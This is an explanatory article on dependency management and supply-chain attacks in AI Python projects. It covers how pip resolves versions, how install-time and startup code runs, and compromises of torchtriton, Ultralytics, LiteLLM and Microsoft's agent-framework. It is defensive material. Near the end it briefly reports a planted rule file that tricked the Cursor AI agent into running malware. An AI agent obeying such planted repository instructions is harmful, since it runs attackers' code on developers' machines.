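# Managing software dependencies and reproducible environments in AI projects to reduce supply-chain risk

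## What an AI project depends on

Software supply-chain risk is the risk of harm from components that other people wrote. AI projects carry a lot of it because almost all of them build on other people's work. A team that wants its own language model usually downloads a pretrained one, adjusts it with libraries that outsiders maintain, and runs the result on compiled code from a hardware vendor. Any of these components can contain a mistake that an attacker later exploits, or malicious code that somebody planted. Dependency management means deciding which components to accept and in which versions. A reproducible environment is a set of installed software that a team can recreate exactly on another machine or a year later.

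A dependency is third-party software that a project needs in order to run. Developers choose their direct dependencies by name. Those packages need other packages, called transitive dependencies, which the team may never have heard of.

### From two lines to a working machine

A small project that fine-tunes a language model, continuing an existing model's training on a modest set of new examples, might list only two packages in its requirements file. The first, `trl`, is a library of training routines from Hugging Face, a company that publishes machine-learning software and hosts models. The second, `torch`, is the package name of PyTorch, the framework that does the numerical work on graphics processors (GPUs).

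The developer passes this file to pip, Python's standard installer, which looks up both names on a package index, a server from which installers fetch packages. Python's main public index is PyPI. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary*, any Python developer may publish packages there as well as download them.

Each package has requirements of its own. *trl 1.0.0* (von Werra, 2026) lists four for TRL: accelerate (1.4.0 or later), datasets (4.7.0 or later), transformers (4.56.2 or later) and packaging (anything above 20.0). Each of these conditions is a version range, which admits every release that satisfies it, including releases that do not exist yet. IBM's *transformers-5.1.0 metadata and description* lists nine more for transformers, the library that holds the model code, including tokenizers from 0.22.0 to 0.23.0 and regex in any version except 2019.12.17. PyTorch's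 *torch 2.15.0* (2026), the index entry for the release of 28 October, adds another fourteen. The two lines have become 28 packages, not counting the requirements of accelerate, datasets or anything further down.

A Python environment can hold only one version of each package, so the installer includes a resolver that picks compatible versions. According to the pip documentation's *Dependency Resolution* page, pip takes the most recent version of a package, reads its requirements, takes the most recent version of each of those, and continues until it has a complete set or finds a conflict. If it finds a conflict, it backtracks and tries a different version of a package it chose earlier. Suppose version 0.44.1 of a coffee package requires a water package from 2.4.2 up to but not including 3.0.0, while version 4.3.0 of a tea package requires exactly water 2.3.1. If a developer requests both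 of those versions, pip stops with an error because no version of water satisfies both. If the developer requests tea without specifying a version, pip can choose tea 4.4.3, which works with water 2.6.1, as does the coffee package.

Because the resolver tries the newest version first, the same two lines install different software on different days. On 30 March 2026, a request for `trl` would have fetched 1.0.0. Hugging Face's *TRL* page on PyPI lists sixteen later releases, and a fresh install now takes the latest compatible one without anyone on the team choosing it.

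Pip downloads a package as either a wheel or a source distribution. A wheel is an archive of exactly the files that pip must copy into place. A source distribution is an archive of source code, from which pip must first build a wheel on the user's machine. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Package Formats* page, pip uses the source distribution when it can find no wheel to install. For packages written in C, C++ or Rust, the wheel contains machine code for one operating system and processor and omits the source files.

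PyPI also shows a hash beside each file, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents that changes if the file changes. pip compares the download with the hash from the index. This catches damaged transfers but not deliberate tampering, because an attacker who can replace a file on the server can also replace its hash. For that reason, pip's strict mode, described on the pip documentation's *Secure installs* page, accepts only hashes that the user already holds locally.

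Several of the 28 packages are distributed as Python packages but consist mainly of very large compiled files. PyTorch requires exact versions of parts of CUDA (NVIDIA's platform for running programs on GPUs), cuDNN (for neural-network operations) and NCCL (for communication between GPUs). The PyTorch wheel for ordinary Linux servers takes up 514 MiB. NVIDIA's matrix library cuBLAS, in its CUDA 12 edition, takes up 581 MB on Linux, and NVIDIA offers no source distribution of it on PyPI, so a reviewer can inspect only machine code. These libraries rely on NVIDIA's GPU driver, which has one part inside the operating system's kernel and another outside it. Neither part appears among the requirements.

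Many teams avoid assembling all their software themselves by starting from a container image, a stored snapshot of a file system with a program and the software it needs. PyTorch publishes one under the name `pytorch/pytorch:latest`. The team writes a Dockerfile, a file of instructions for building an image, to add its own packages to this base. The new image inherits whatever the base contains. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that no single file lists all the resulting components, because they come from all the image's layers combined. They also note that when NVIDIA patches a shared base image, the update changes every training job and deployed service that inherits from it.

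That leaves the model. The short example script on the TRL page names a model, `Qwen/Qwen2.5-0.5B`, and a dataset, `trl-lib/Capybara`, but gives no version for either. Both come from Hugging Face's model hub, a site that hosts pretrained models for download. Hugging Face counts over a million checkpoints (saved sets of model weights) on the hub for the Transformers library alone. A download from the hub is a folder containing the weights, configuration files, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model processes. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that publishers usually distribute the tokenizer and weights together because their vocabularies have to match. But no resolver enforces matches of this kind. An adapter, a small add-on trained against one particular checkpoint, will load against a different version of that checkpoint and then behave unpredictably, and no package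 manager will report an error.

### When third-party code runs

A downloaded file does nothing until a program executes it. In the fine-tuning project, this can happen at four points, and a defence that covers one may not protect the others.

When pip installs a package from a source distribution, it runs build code that the package's publisher wrote, with the user's own permissions. In older projects, this code is in a file called `setup.py`. Newer projects name a build backend, a separate library that builds the package in an isolated environment. This isolation only keeps the build's packages apart from the user's packages; the build code can still read the user's files, as the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* explains. According to a count by Christopher Ariza at the PyTexas 2026 conference, cited on the same page, 454 of the top 1,000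 PyPI packages still ship a `setup.py`. Even a request only to download a source distribution can make pip build it and run its code, as zahlman shows in *Python packaging*.

Wheels, which are pre-built packages, do not run their own code during installation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Malicious Third-Party Dependencies* (Ladisa, Sahin and colleagues, 2023) compared seven package ecosystems and found three techniques for running code at install time. Only one, putting code in the build script, works in Python, and wheels have no build script. A team can therefore tell pip to refuse source distributions. Installation then fails for any package without a wheel for the team's platform, which is perhaps why pip does not refuse source distributions by default. A contributor to the Python forum thread *Idea* described a change to that default as still in progress.

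*When Python starts.* A wheel can still install files that run later. Python reads files ending in `.pth` in its package directory. Most lines in them name folders to search for modules, but Python executes any line that begins with `import`. According to the Python documentation's *site* page, this happens every time the interpreter starts, whether or not any program uses the package. A malicious release of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, used this method in March 2026. Python also imports a module called `sitecustomize` at startup if it finds one, so a package can run code the same way by adding a file with that name to the directory.

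Python 3.15 began to retire the `import` lines in `.pth` files, and Python 3.18 and 3.19 will ignore them. The replacement is a file ending in `.start`, which names functions that Python also calls at every start. Warsaw (2026) concedes in *PEP 829*, the proposal behind the change, that a malicious package can still run code this way. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook describes the change as closing the route, which is true of the `.pth` line but somewhat generous otherwise. In the forum thread *PEP 829*, Python's Steering Council asked Warsaw to state outright that the broader threat had not changed. The change does make auditing easier, because auditors can list the `.start` files and read the named functions, where before they had to decipher a one-line program.

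When a script imports a package, Python executes the package's opening file, `__init__.py`. Packages are designed to work this way, so it is hard to forbid. In April 2026, two malicious releases of lightning, a training library, started a background thread on import, while the import itself returned as normal. Ladisa and colleagues list techniques that attackers can use to delay the harm by placing code in a commonly used method, or in the constructor of a popular class, where it does not run until the program calls it.

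Loading some model files can run code, although developers tend to think of it as reading data. This is especially true of files in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, which can call functions while they are being loaded. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a February 2024 disclosure of roughly one hundred models on Hugging Face with payloads that ran on any machine that loaded them. A team can't prevent this by changing its list of Python packages, because the model isn't on that list.

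### How large the chain gets

Cesarano and Monperrus also measured a complete AI system, from data collection to the servers that answer users. They listed candidate open-source projects for each role in such a system, with a large language model proposing names and supporting references. They kept a candidate only if a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog, documented its use in production. The final set has 48 projects, with at least one for every role, each fixed to a released version.

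The 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Resolving those dependencies through the package managers of six ecosystems added 11,508 transitive packages and 309 million lines, for a total of roughly 392 million. Transitive resolution therefore adds nearly four lines for every line in the projects an operator picked. Shared infrastructure, such as container, build and monitoring software, accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines. Much of what an AI team relies on is therefore not specific to AI, and an attacker can reach it without knowing anything about machine learning.

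The totals describe a whole stack, and no single fine-tuning script pulls in all of it. Cesarano and Monperrus call their selection representative rather than exhaustive, and a different 48 would give a different number. The count is also too low in some places. For C and C++ projects, they counted only the direct dependencies listed in build files, which is a real gap because so much GPU software is C++. GPU drivers are missing because no package manager resolves them. The line counter skipped vendored code, meaning copies of other people's software inside a project's own files. Model weights have no lines to count, although an attacker can tamper with them too. The figure is best read as the amount of code that an operator accepts mostly unseen. It does not measure how much of that code ever runs or contains a flaw.

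### Old flaws and new malware

A package can have a known vulnerability, which is a publicly recorded flaw in honestly written software, usually with a CVE number from a public catalogue of such flaws. It can also be a malicious release, a version that someone published to harm those who install it, often under the name of a trusted project.

*Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026), a study of Python libraries written to need no third-party packages, measures known vulnerabilities and the risk of injected code separately. For known vulnerabilities it uses pip-audit, which compares installed packages with a public database of flaws. For injected code it counts the PyPI accounts that maintain the packages, since an attacker who takes over one account can publish malicious code to everyone who uses its packages. A project in which pip-audit finds no flaws could still depend on hundreds of accounts.

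Old and new versions of a package carry different risks. Researchers often find a flaw long after a release, the maintainers fix it in a newer version, and the database then marks the older ones as vulnerable. A project that never updates therefore collects known vulnerabilities even if its own code doesn't change. A malicious release does most of its damage in the exposure window between its upload and its removal or quarantine. Most compromised releases disappear from the index within hours or days, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. The people who install one in that time are mostly those who take the newest version, which the resolver selects unless someone restricts it.

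Updating dependencies protects a project from known vulnerabilities but exposes it to malicious releases. Vulnerability scanners detect only disclosed problems, so they are nearly useless in the first hours of an attack. A dependency cooldown, which ignores versions released in the last few days, gives others time to spot malware but delays urgent fixes for just as long. New versions can also introduce new flaws. A project that locked its versions while a malicious release was available can keep trying to install that release after others have moved on, and if an attacker created the whole package, no old version is safe.

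A team faces this conflict at every stage of its work. It first needs to understand how attackers get malicious releases installed, because that determines which packages and version ranges are sensible to choose. It then records exact versions and file hashes in a lock file, sets a rule for taking updates, and makes sure it can rebuild the same environment elsewhere, including the base image. Next, it needs to know how loading a model can run code and how to check a model file before loading it. For both packages and models, the team can ask for evidence of who built them and from what. A bad component may still get through, so the last step is to limit what it can reach and clean up after it.

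## How attackers reach machine-learning packages

Most malware on PyPI arrives in newly created packages, often with names that resemble popular ones. The cases in this section are more dangerous because the victims had asked for the right package by its correct name. PyPI's *Incident Report* on two compromises in March 2026 describes how attackers get malicious code into an established package. Some attack the project's repository, release process or accounts directly, while others steal publishing keys from developers who have installed earlier malware. An older route needs no access to the real project.

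### A private name on the public index

PyTorch publishes daily compiled versions, called nightly builds, on its own package index for people who want the latest changes. In December 2022, these builds depended on a package called `torchtriton`, which PyTorch kept on the same index. Somebody then uploaded a different package to PyPI under that name. Pip installed the package from PyPI by default because PyPI took precedence over PyTorch's index (PyTorch, 2022). The security company Wiz calls this kind of attack dependency confusion in *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022).

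Anyone who installed the PyTorch nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package. It contained a program that read environment variables, SSH keys, the user's Git settings and the first 1,000 files in the home directory, skipping files of 99,999 bytes or more. The program sent this data out in encrypted DNS queries, which computers normally use to look up website addresses. It ran only when something imported `triton`, which PyTorch does not do by default, so some affected machines never ran it. The package's creator later denied malicious intent and said that the collected data had been deleted, but victims could not check whether it had been.

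PyTorch renamed the dependency `pytorch-triton` and registered a dummy package on PyPI to hold the name. The stable release was never affected.

A project is open to this attack if it installs from both PyPI and a private or vendor index, and somebody else could claim one of the private names on PyPI. Machine-learning teams are often in this position because they take GPU builds from vendors' indexes or keep internal packages on a company server. Checking the names in the requirements file isn't enough, because a malicious package can be a transitive dependency. People who installed the nightly build had asked for `torch`, which brought in `torchtriton`.

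### A poisoned build cache

Ultralytics makes YOLO11, a widely used model for detecting objects in images. Between 4 and 7 December 2024, attackers published four malicious versions of the company's Python package.

PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces the malicious Ultralytics versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 to the project's build pipeline, which ran on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. These jobs save files in a cache so that later jobs need not download or compile them again. The attacker tampered with the cache used by the release job, which then built a malicious package and published it to PyPI with the project's own permissions. Reading the source code on GitHub would not have revealed the attack, because the malicious code entered during the build.

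An outsider can get into a pipeline through a "pwn request", the technique named in the title of Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). The attacker opens a pull request (a proposed change to the project), which automatically starts a job. GitHub gives most jobs started by strangers very limited rights, but the `pull_request_target` trigger runs the job with the project's own rights. If that job executes the proposed code, or inserts text such as the request's title into a command, the attacker's instructions run inside the pipeline. PyPI advises maintainers to avoid this trigger and to keep shared caches out of release builds.

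Ultralytics removed both versions and released 8.3.43, a clean replacement. On 7 December the attacker published 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, this time using a PyPI API token, a long-lived password for uploading packages. The token was still available to the pipeline, possibly left over from before the project adopted trusted publishing, in which PyPI accepts short-lived credentials from a named pipeline. PyPI's investigators could tell that the attacker had changed methods because the later uploads had no publishing record and matched no activity in the repository.

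According to Snyk, Ultralytics version 8.3.41 stayed available for about 12 hours, 8.3.42 for one hour and 8.3.45 for about eight. TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware* reports that victims received XMRig, a program that mines cryptocurrency on their processors. Later attackers mostly targeted credentials.

A project that publishes packages may be vulnerable to this route if it runs jobs on strangers' pull requests and builds its releases on the same service. Old tokens in the pipeline's settings increase the risk. Users can do little to detect the problem in advance, since the malicious release comes from the same pipeline as the legitimate ones.

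### Publishing keys stolen through a security scanner

LiteLLM, a library that gives programs a single interface to many AI providers, lost its publishing keys in March 2026 because of a weakness in the pipeline of Trivy, an open-source vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security. According to Trend Micro (2026), an attacker exploited a badly configured `pull_request_target` job in that pipeline in late February and stole an automated account's access token.

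Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials over a few days, but it did not revoke all the old ones at once. During that time, an attacker with a token that still worked could have read the new credentials. Aqua gave this as its explanation for the attack that followed, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). On 19 March, TeamPCP, a criminal group that emerged in late 2025, moved 76 of the 77 release tags of Trivy's GitHub action to malicious code. A tag is a readable label for one version of the code, and anyone with sufficient rights in a repository can point it at something else. Pipelines that requested Trivy by tag therefore began to run the attackers' code, although nobody had edited the pipelines.

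LiteLLM's pipeline was one of those that installed Trivy automatically. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company that maintains LiteLLM, name three weaknesses that made the theft possible. They had not pinned Trivy to one version, all the steps of their pipeline shared one environment, and that environment held permanent passwords for publishing to PyPI and to container image registries. Trivy could therefore read publishing passwords it did not need. Pinning Trivy to a version from before the attack, or running the scan somewhere without the passwords, would probably have prevented the theft.

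On 24 March at 10:39 UTC the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 straight to PyPI, bypassing the project's pipeline, and uploaded 1.82.8 soon afterwards. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) places the malicious code of 1.82.7 in `proxy_server.py`, the file behind LiteLLM's gateway server, so the malware ran only when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 had the same code and also a start-up file, `litellm_init.pth`, which Python executes each time it starts. PyPI's report instead describes the malware as running on install, which is imprecise for 1.82.7 but nearly right for 1.82.8, because the next Python process after installation would have started the malware.

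The start-up file also led to the attack's discovery. Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, found his machine frozen shortly after Python started. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the malware launched a new Python process, which read the start-up file and launched another, and so on until the memory ran out. The attackers had not intended this, and without the bug the releases might well have stayed on PyPI for longer.

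LiteLLM and PyPI also disagree on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. PyPI reports 2 hours 32 minutes, with 1 hour 19 minutes from upload to the first report and another 1 hour 12 minutes to quarantine. PyPI's figure is better for planning because its own staff imposed the quarantine and its report breaks the time down. LiteLLM asks everyone who installed the package before 16:00 UTC that day to check their systems.

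The official LiteLLM container image was unaffected because its recipe pinned package versions. People who had never chosen LiteLLM could still receive the malware, because agent frameworks and similar tools install LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. The Trivy theft also led to malicious releases of `telnyx`, another Python package, which were available for 3 hours 42 minutes. PyPI automatically quarantined the package after trusted reporters flagged it, but this took 1 hour 57 minutes from the first report, longer than for LiteLLM.

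### What the download numbers show

PyPI counted just over 119,000 downloads of the two malicious LiteLLM versions. It then compared this with the package's normal traffic to estimate how many users take whatever version is newest. LiteLLM usually gets 15 to 20 million installs a week, which PyPI averages to about 1,700 a minute. The exposure window was 152 minutes, so:

- expected installs in the window: 1,700 × 152 ≈ 258,000
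- share that fetched a malicious version: 119,000 ÷ 258,000 ≈ 46%

PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installs were unpinned and fetched the latest version. This roughly matches the range implied by the uncertainty in weekly traffic, since the share is 53% at 15 million installs a week and 39% at 20 million.

The 46% figure assumes that traffic during the attack matched the weekly average, which includes nights and weekends. The attack happened on a Tuesday during European working hours, so traffic may have been above average, which would make the true share lower. Some of the downloads may also have come from careful teams whose tools were updating a lock file that morning. Even allowing for both possibilities, a large minority of installs probably had nothing to stop them from taking a release that was minutes old.

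The download count is a much weaker measure of victims. A download record proves only that some program fetched the file, and it may have been a security company's scanner or an index mirror. A build job that starts from an empty machine adds a download every time it runs. Fetching 1.82.7 also did no harm unless a program later loaded the gateway server. But the count can also be too low, because a company's internal mirror can fetch a file once and pass it to hundreds of machines.

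In August 2026 Hudson Rock, a firm that analyses stolen credentials, obtained a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the March attack on LiteLLM. The archive holds 433,909 files, according to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026). Hudson Rock linked 118,829 dumps from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK, another security company, used a separate dataset and put the number of exposed organisations at close to 2,500, but stressed that exposure is not a confirmed breach. Many of the files contain working secrets but nothing that identifies their owner, so some organisations may not know their data is in the archive.

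### An official publisher account

On 17 November 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of `agent-framework`, the package for Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building AI agents. The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026) reports that version 1.26.2 followed version 1.26.1 by 33 minutes. Both came from Microsoft's genuine PyPI publisher, so checking the publisher's name would not have revealed a problem. When Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) summarised the investigations, nobody had explained how the attacker obtained the right to publish. The attacker could have used a stolen token, a hijacked pipeline or a compromised employee.

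PyPI quarantined version 1.26.1 of Microsoft's Agent Framework package after 31 minutes. The attacker uploaded 1.26.2 two minutes later, and PyPI removed it after about eight minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026). The second upload shows that removing a malicious file does not revoke the attacker's access.

The malware ran without anyone importing the package, because each malicious wheel put a small `.pth` file into `site-packages`, the environment's package directory, and Python executes the `import` lines in such files every time it starts. In version 1.26.2, the file was 23 bytes long and contained a single `import` line, according to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten*. That line imported a module from the same wheel, and the module stole the credentials before the user's own program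 began to run.

The malware would therefore run even if the user's program never imported Agent Framework. Running a notebook or a test in the same environment would set it off, and so would running pip, which is itself a Python program. A developer who heard the news and used pip to check the installed version would have started the stealer again.

Nothing else seemed wrong, because the package kept working. `agent-framework` is a meta-package, which mainly pulls in other packages, and both malicious versions still pulled in the genuine core library. In 1.26.2 the attacker also restored Microsoft's original opening file for the package, so someone who inspected only that file would have seen no change.

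TechRadar estimates that the malicious versions were downloaded around 150 times, based on the package's average of about 6,900 downloads a day, or 287 an hour. At that rate, there would have been 148 downloads in the 31 minutes that 1.26.1 was available, or 187 including the eight minutes of 1.26.2. The estimate assumes that every download took the newest version. If the share was closer to the 46% in the LiteLLM case, the number would be below 100. None of these figures comes from a count of actual downloads of the malicious versions.

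A project locked to 1.26.0 would have kept installing that version. Only a lock file written during the minutes when a malicious version was available could have recorded one, so IT-Administrator's claim that lock files would not have helped is too strong.

### Other compromises in 2026

Attackers compromised at least two more machine-learning packages during the year, `lightning` and `mistralai`. *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security* (Paganini, 2026) covers the attack on `lightning`, a training library. LiteLLM described the compromise of `mistralai`, the Python client of the AI company Mistral, in a notice telling its own users that they were not affected. Attackers also attacked LiteLLM a second time, in October.

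| Package | Date | Route | Malicious versions | Trigger | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `lightning` | April 2026 | Unknown | 2.6.3, one of two | Importing the package | No firm figure; removed by the end of April |
| `mistralai` | 11 May 2026 | Campaign that also hit over 170 packages on npm, the JavaScript index | 2.4.6 | Importing the package | No firm figure |
| `litellm` | 21 October 2026 | Leaked key, then stolen GitHub tokens | 1.107.0 | Any start of Python | 1 h 44 min on PyPI; up to 2 h 34 min for container images |

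What triggers the malicious code affects whether a project can rule out harm. LiteLLM could rule out harm from `mistralai` because it calls Mistral's service directly over the web and never imports that package. A project with LiteLLM 1.107.0 installed could not rule out harm in the same way if Python had started in that environment, even if the project never imported LiteLLM.

In the October attack, the attacker used LiteLLM's own release pipeline to build, sign and publish the malware, even though the project had rebuilt its release process after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that releases now went through a private repository and trusted publishing, that the project signed its container images, and that only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish.

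Early reports, including that one, said that the attacker had found GitHub tokens in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server. LiteLLM later withdrew parts of its early account. The cause it settled on, set out by Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, was a master key that had been committed to a public repository in May. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the steps:

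1. On 27 May a configuration file with the master key to an experimental internal platform for AI agents went into a public repository. The team noticed and flagged the keys in it, but nobody revoked the master key.
2. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the platform. The platform filed pull requests with the personal GitHub token of the organisation's owner, so the attacker now had owner-level access to every repository.
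3. The attacker planted pipeline jobs that collected secrets and obtained the tokens of two more engineers.
4. Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed its release rule so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release. The attacker triggered the malicious release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The rule had been relaxed so that two engineers could ship bug fixes to customers every day. It still required two people, but GitHub could check only that the two tokens belonged to different accounts. The altered release job took its source from a repository called `Berri-AI/litellm`, whose name differs from the real `BerriAI/litellm` only by a hyphen. The source code LiteLLM published under the 1.107.0 tag was not compromised.

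Security firms spotted the malicious release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), but it stayed on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, so most of the exposure came after detection. The window was longer for container images because the tags `latest` and `main-stable` pointed to the malicious build until 14:20, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Teams that had been safe in March because they used the official image were exposed this time if they followed one of those tags.

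Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version, and Martin (2026) reports the same figure in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. PyPI's method from March can be applied here. The security company Socket puts LiteLLM's traffic at about 23 million downloads a week, or 2,280 a minute, which makes 237,000 over 104 minutes. The malicious version accounts for about 21% of that, less than half the share in March, although both attacks fell on a weekday at a similar hour. Users may have become more careful about taking new releases, but the two counts come from different sources, which could explain some of the gap.

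### Why AI machines attract attackers

Machines that run AI software tend to hold keys that are worth money. LiteLLM is an obvious target because it sits between a company's applications and its AI providers, so it often has access to the API keys for all those providers. The October malware tried to read the provider keys stored in LiteLLM's database. It also looked for the login files of coding assistants such as Codex, Claude and Cursor, along with the usual cloud credentials and SSH keys. About four and a half hours after the data left the victims' systems, Wiz saw the attackers testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to find out which AI models the accounts could access on Amazon's Bedrock service. Wiz links this to LLMjacking, in which criminals run AI models at the account owner's expense.

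The `agent-framework` malware collected Hugging Face tokens, among other things. If a token allows uploads, whoever holds it can replace the owner's model files, and anyone who later downloads those models will receive the replacements.

Build machines are even more useful to attackers because many can publish software, and they can often get new credentials. Cloud platforms let a build job request a short-lived identity token so that the team doesn't have to store a password on the machine. Malicious code running in the job can make the same request. The `agent-framework` malware tried to do so on Azure and, in version 1.26.2, on GitHub Actions, though the security firm StepSecurity found no confirmation that any platform issued it a token. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder argues that a build system able to request tokens "is itself a credential", so replacing the stored passwords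 is an incomplete response.

PyPI describes a cycle in which malware steals publishing tokens from the developers and build machines that install it, and attackers use those tokens to put malware into more packages. The Trivy compromise led to malicious releases of LiteLLM and `telnyx` in this way, and the LiteLLM releases then collected secrets from thousands of build jobs at other companies.

Attackers can return long after the original break-in if nobody revokes the stolen credentials. Aqua's slow replacement of credentials let attackers back into Trivy, a forgotten API token let them back into Ultralytics, and LiteLLM's master key stayed valid for almost five months after the team noticed the leak. StepSecurity found the same pattern in attacks on Microsoft's repositories, where attackers used one contributor's account for an attack on PyPI on 19 May 2026 and again to plant malicious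 files in an Azure repository on 5 June. Either Microsoft had not replaced all the stolen credentials, or the malware had compromised the contributor again.

Some of the files planted in June targeted developers' tools. One ran the malware when a developer opened the project folder in the editor VS Code, and another ran it when a session of Google's Gemini command-line assistant started in that folder. A third was a rule that tricked the AI agent in the editor Cursor into running the malware. A developer could therefore be infected by opening a copy of a trusted repository, without installing any package. If the developer's machine also held a publishing token, the attackers could use it to compromise the packages that developer maintains.

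## Choosing packages and versions

Each package a project adds makes it depend on the security of the maintainers' accounts and build pipelines, which attackers can break into, as they did with LiteLLM and Ultralytics. The package may also contain accidental mistakes. A team can reduce both risks by adding fewer packages and checking the versions it accepts.

### Whether to add a package

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of how well AI coding agents decide whether to add a package. These agents are programs that use a language model to edit files and run commands. In one example, a project must read dates in a standard format and already includes `dateutil`, which can do this. An agent fails if it adds another date package or writes its own parser. In another example, a project must verify a cryptographic signature,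 and the agent should use an approved library because homemade cryptography is unsafe. Using as few packages as possible is therefore not always the safest choice.

The size of a package's dependency tree is harder to judge, since a requirements file usually names only direct dependencies. The vulnerability scanner pip-audit can measure it. Its `--dry-run` option prints how many packages it would check, so running it with and without the candidate package shows how many the candidate adds. Both runs should take place in a disposable environment without credentials. According to PyPI's *pip-audit* documentation, auditing a requirements file is functionally equivalent to installing it, so a malicious source distribution could run its build code during the audit.

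Maintenance matters because someone has to fix newly found flaws. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined 890 recorded flaws in packages that language-model projects use. Maintainers had fixed 68.9% of them before the flaws became public and 28% afterwards, with a median delay of 25 days. The remaining 3.1%, mostly in less popular projects, had no fix. Liu and colleagues advise choosing packages with active maintainers and a history of timely updates. Popularity is only a rough substitute for these criteria, and it does not deter attackers.

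The availability of fixes when flaws become public is a more useful measure of a package's quality than the number of recorded flaws. TensorFlow (a machine-learning framework), Django (a web framework) and Ansible (a tool for configuring servers) account for 632 of the 890 flaws. Security researchers examine well-known packages closely, so a package with no recorded flaws may be one that nobody has checked.

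### How a scanner matches versions

pip-audit works from package names and version numbers. It collects these from the current environment, or works them out from a requirements file, and looks them up in the Python Packaging Advisory Database, a public collection of reports on flaws in Python packages. Each report gives the versions that a flaw affects. If an installed version is among them, pip-audit prints the package, the version, the report's identifier and any versions that contain a fix. It then finishes with exit code 1, where a clean result gives 0, so a build pipeline can stop automatically when there is a match.

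vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on servers, had a serious flaw of this kind in 2026. An attacker could run commands on a server by getting it to process a specially made video. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), the flaw's entry in the main public catalogue, gives the affected versions as 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) holds the same information in the form that scanners read, and also lists the 18 affected releases one by one.

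A scan of a server running vLLM 0.13.0 therefore finds a match and recommends 0.14.1. It finds no match for this flaw on servers running 0.14.1 or versions older than 0.8.3, the release where the flaw first appeared. Those older versions may have other flaws.

If a package has several flaws, the team needs a version that fixes all of them. In an example from the pip-audit documentation, Flask 0.5 has one flaw fixed in 0.12.3 and another fixed in 1.0, so upgrading to 0.12.3 would leave the second flaw in place.

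A scan of the requirements file can also give a different result from a scan of the server. If the file says `vllm>=0.8.3`, pip-audit resolves it as a new installation would, so it will probably check the newest release, which contains the fix. A server set up a year ago could still be running 0.13.0. It is safer to scan the installed environment, or the lock file that records its exact versions.

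The vLLM flaw also shows that advisories can take time to spread. MITRE's entry dates from 2 February 2026, but the Python database had no corresponding entry until 29 June. pip-audit can also report flaws under GitHub's advisory numbers, so it may have found this one earlier. It can query OSV too, a wider database of flaws in open-source software, and checking both databases takes little effort.

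### False alarms and missed flaws

A match means that the installed version contains a recorded flaw, but an attacker may have no way to reach it. According to OSV, the vLLM flaw does not affect servers that aren't running a video model. A server with a text-only model still gets the match, with the same severity score of 9.8 out of 10. More generally, version matching cannot detect whether a project calls the faulty function.

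pip-audit lets users ignore a report by its identifier. A team that does so should write down the reason, because the situation can change. If the text-only server later gets a video model, the ignored flaw becomes dangerous and the scanner will stay silent about it. Upgrading is often less work than proving that a flaw is out of reach.

Scanners also miss undisclosed flaws and new malicious releases. PyPI's page for pip-audit states that users must not rely on the tool to protect them from malicious packages.

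Vulnerability scanners can also miss flaws in compiled libraries inside Python packages. Part of the vLLM problem was in FFmpeg, a video library written in C, which the OpenCV image-processing package includes in its wheel. The advisory lists only `vllm` as the affected Python package, so it would not match another program that uses the same OpenCV wheel to read videos from strangers, even though that program could contain the same faulty decoder. According to the pip-audit documentation, its sources are unlikely to cover such libraries because a Python package's version is a poor indicator of the version of the library inside it.

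Source code copied from another project causes the same difficulty because the scanner has no package name or version to look up. The team itself has to record the code's origin, for example in its SBOM, a machine-readable list of the components in a product.

### Versions in language-model repositories

Many teams start from the requirements file that a model's developers published. Liu and colleagues checked the versions listed in such files, in the GitHub repositories of 52 open-source language models, against a vulnerability database from Snyk, a security company. They report that 75.8% of the repositories with dependency files listed at least one vulnerable package version.

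That figure represents 25 of 33 repositories, but elsewhere the paper counts only 30 repositories with such files. If 30 is correct, the share could be from 73% to 83%, depending on how many of the three extra repositories were among the 25. The conclusion holds either way. However, the abstract applies the 75.8% to all 52 models, and 25 is only 48% of 52. Repositories without dependency files may be no safer, because their users have to guess which versions to install.

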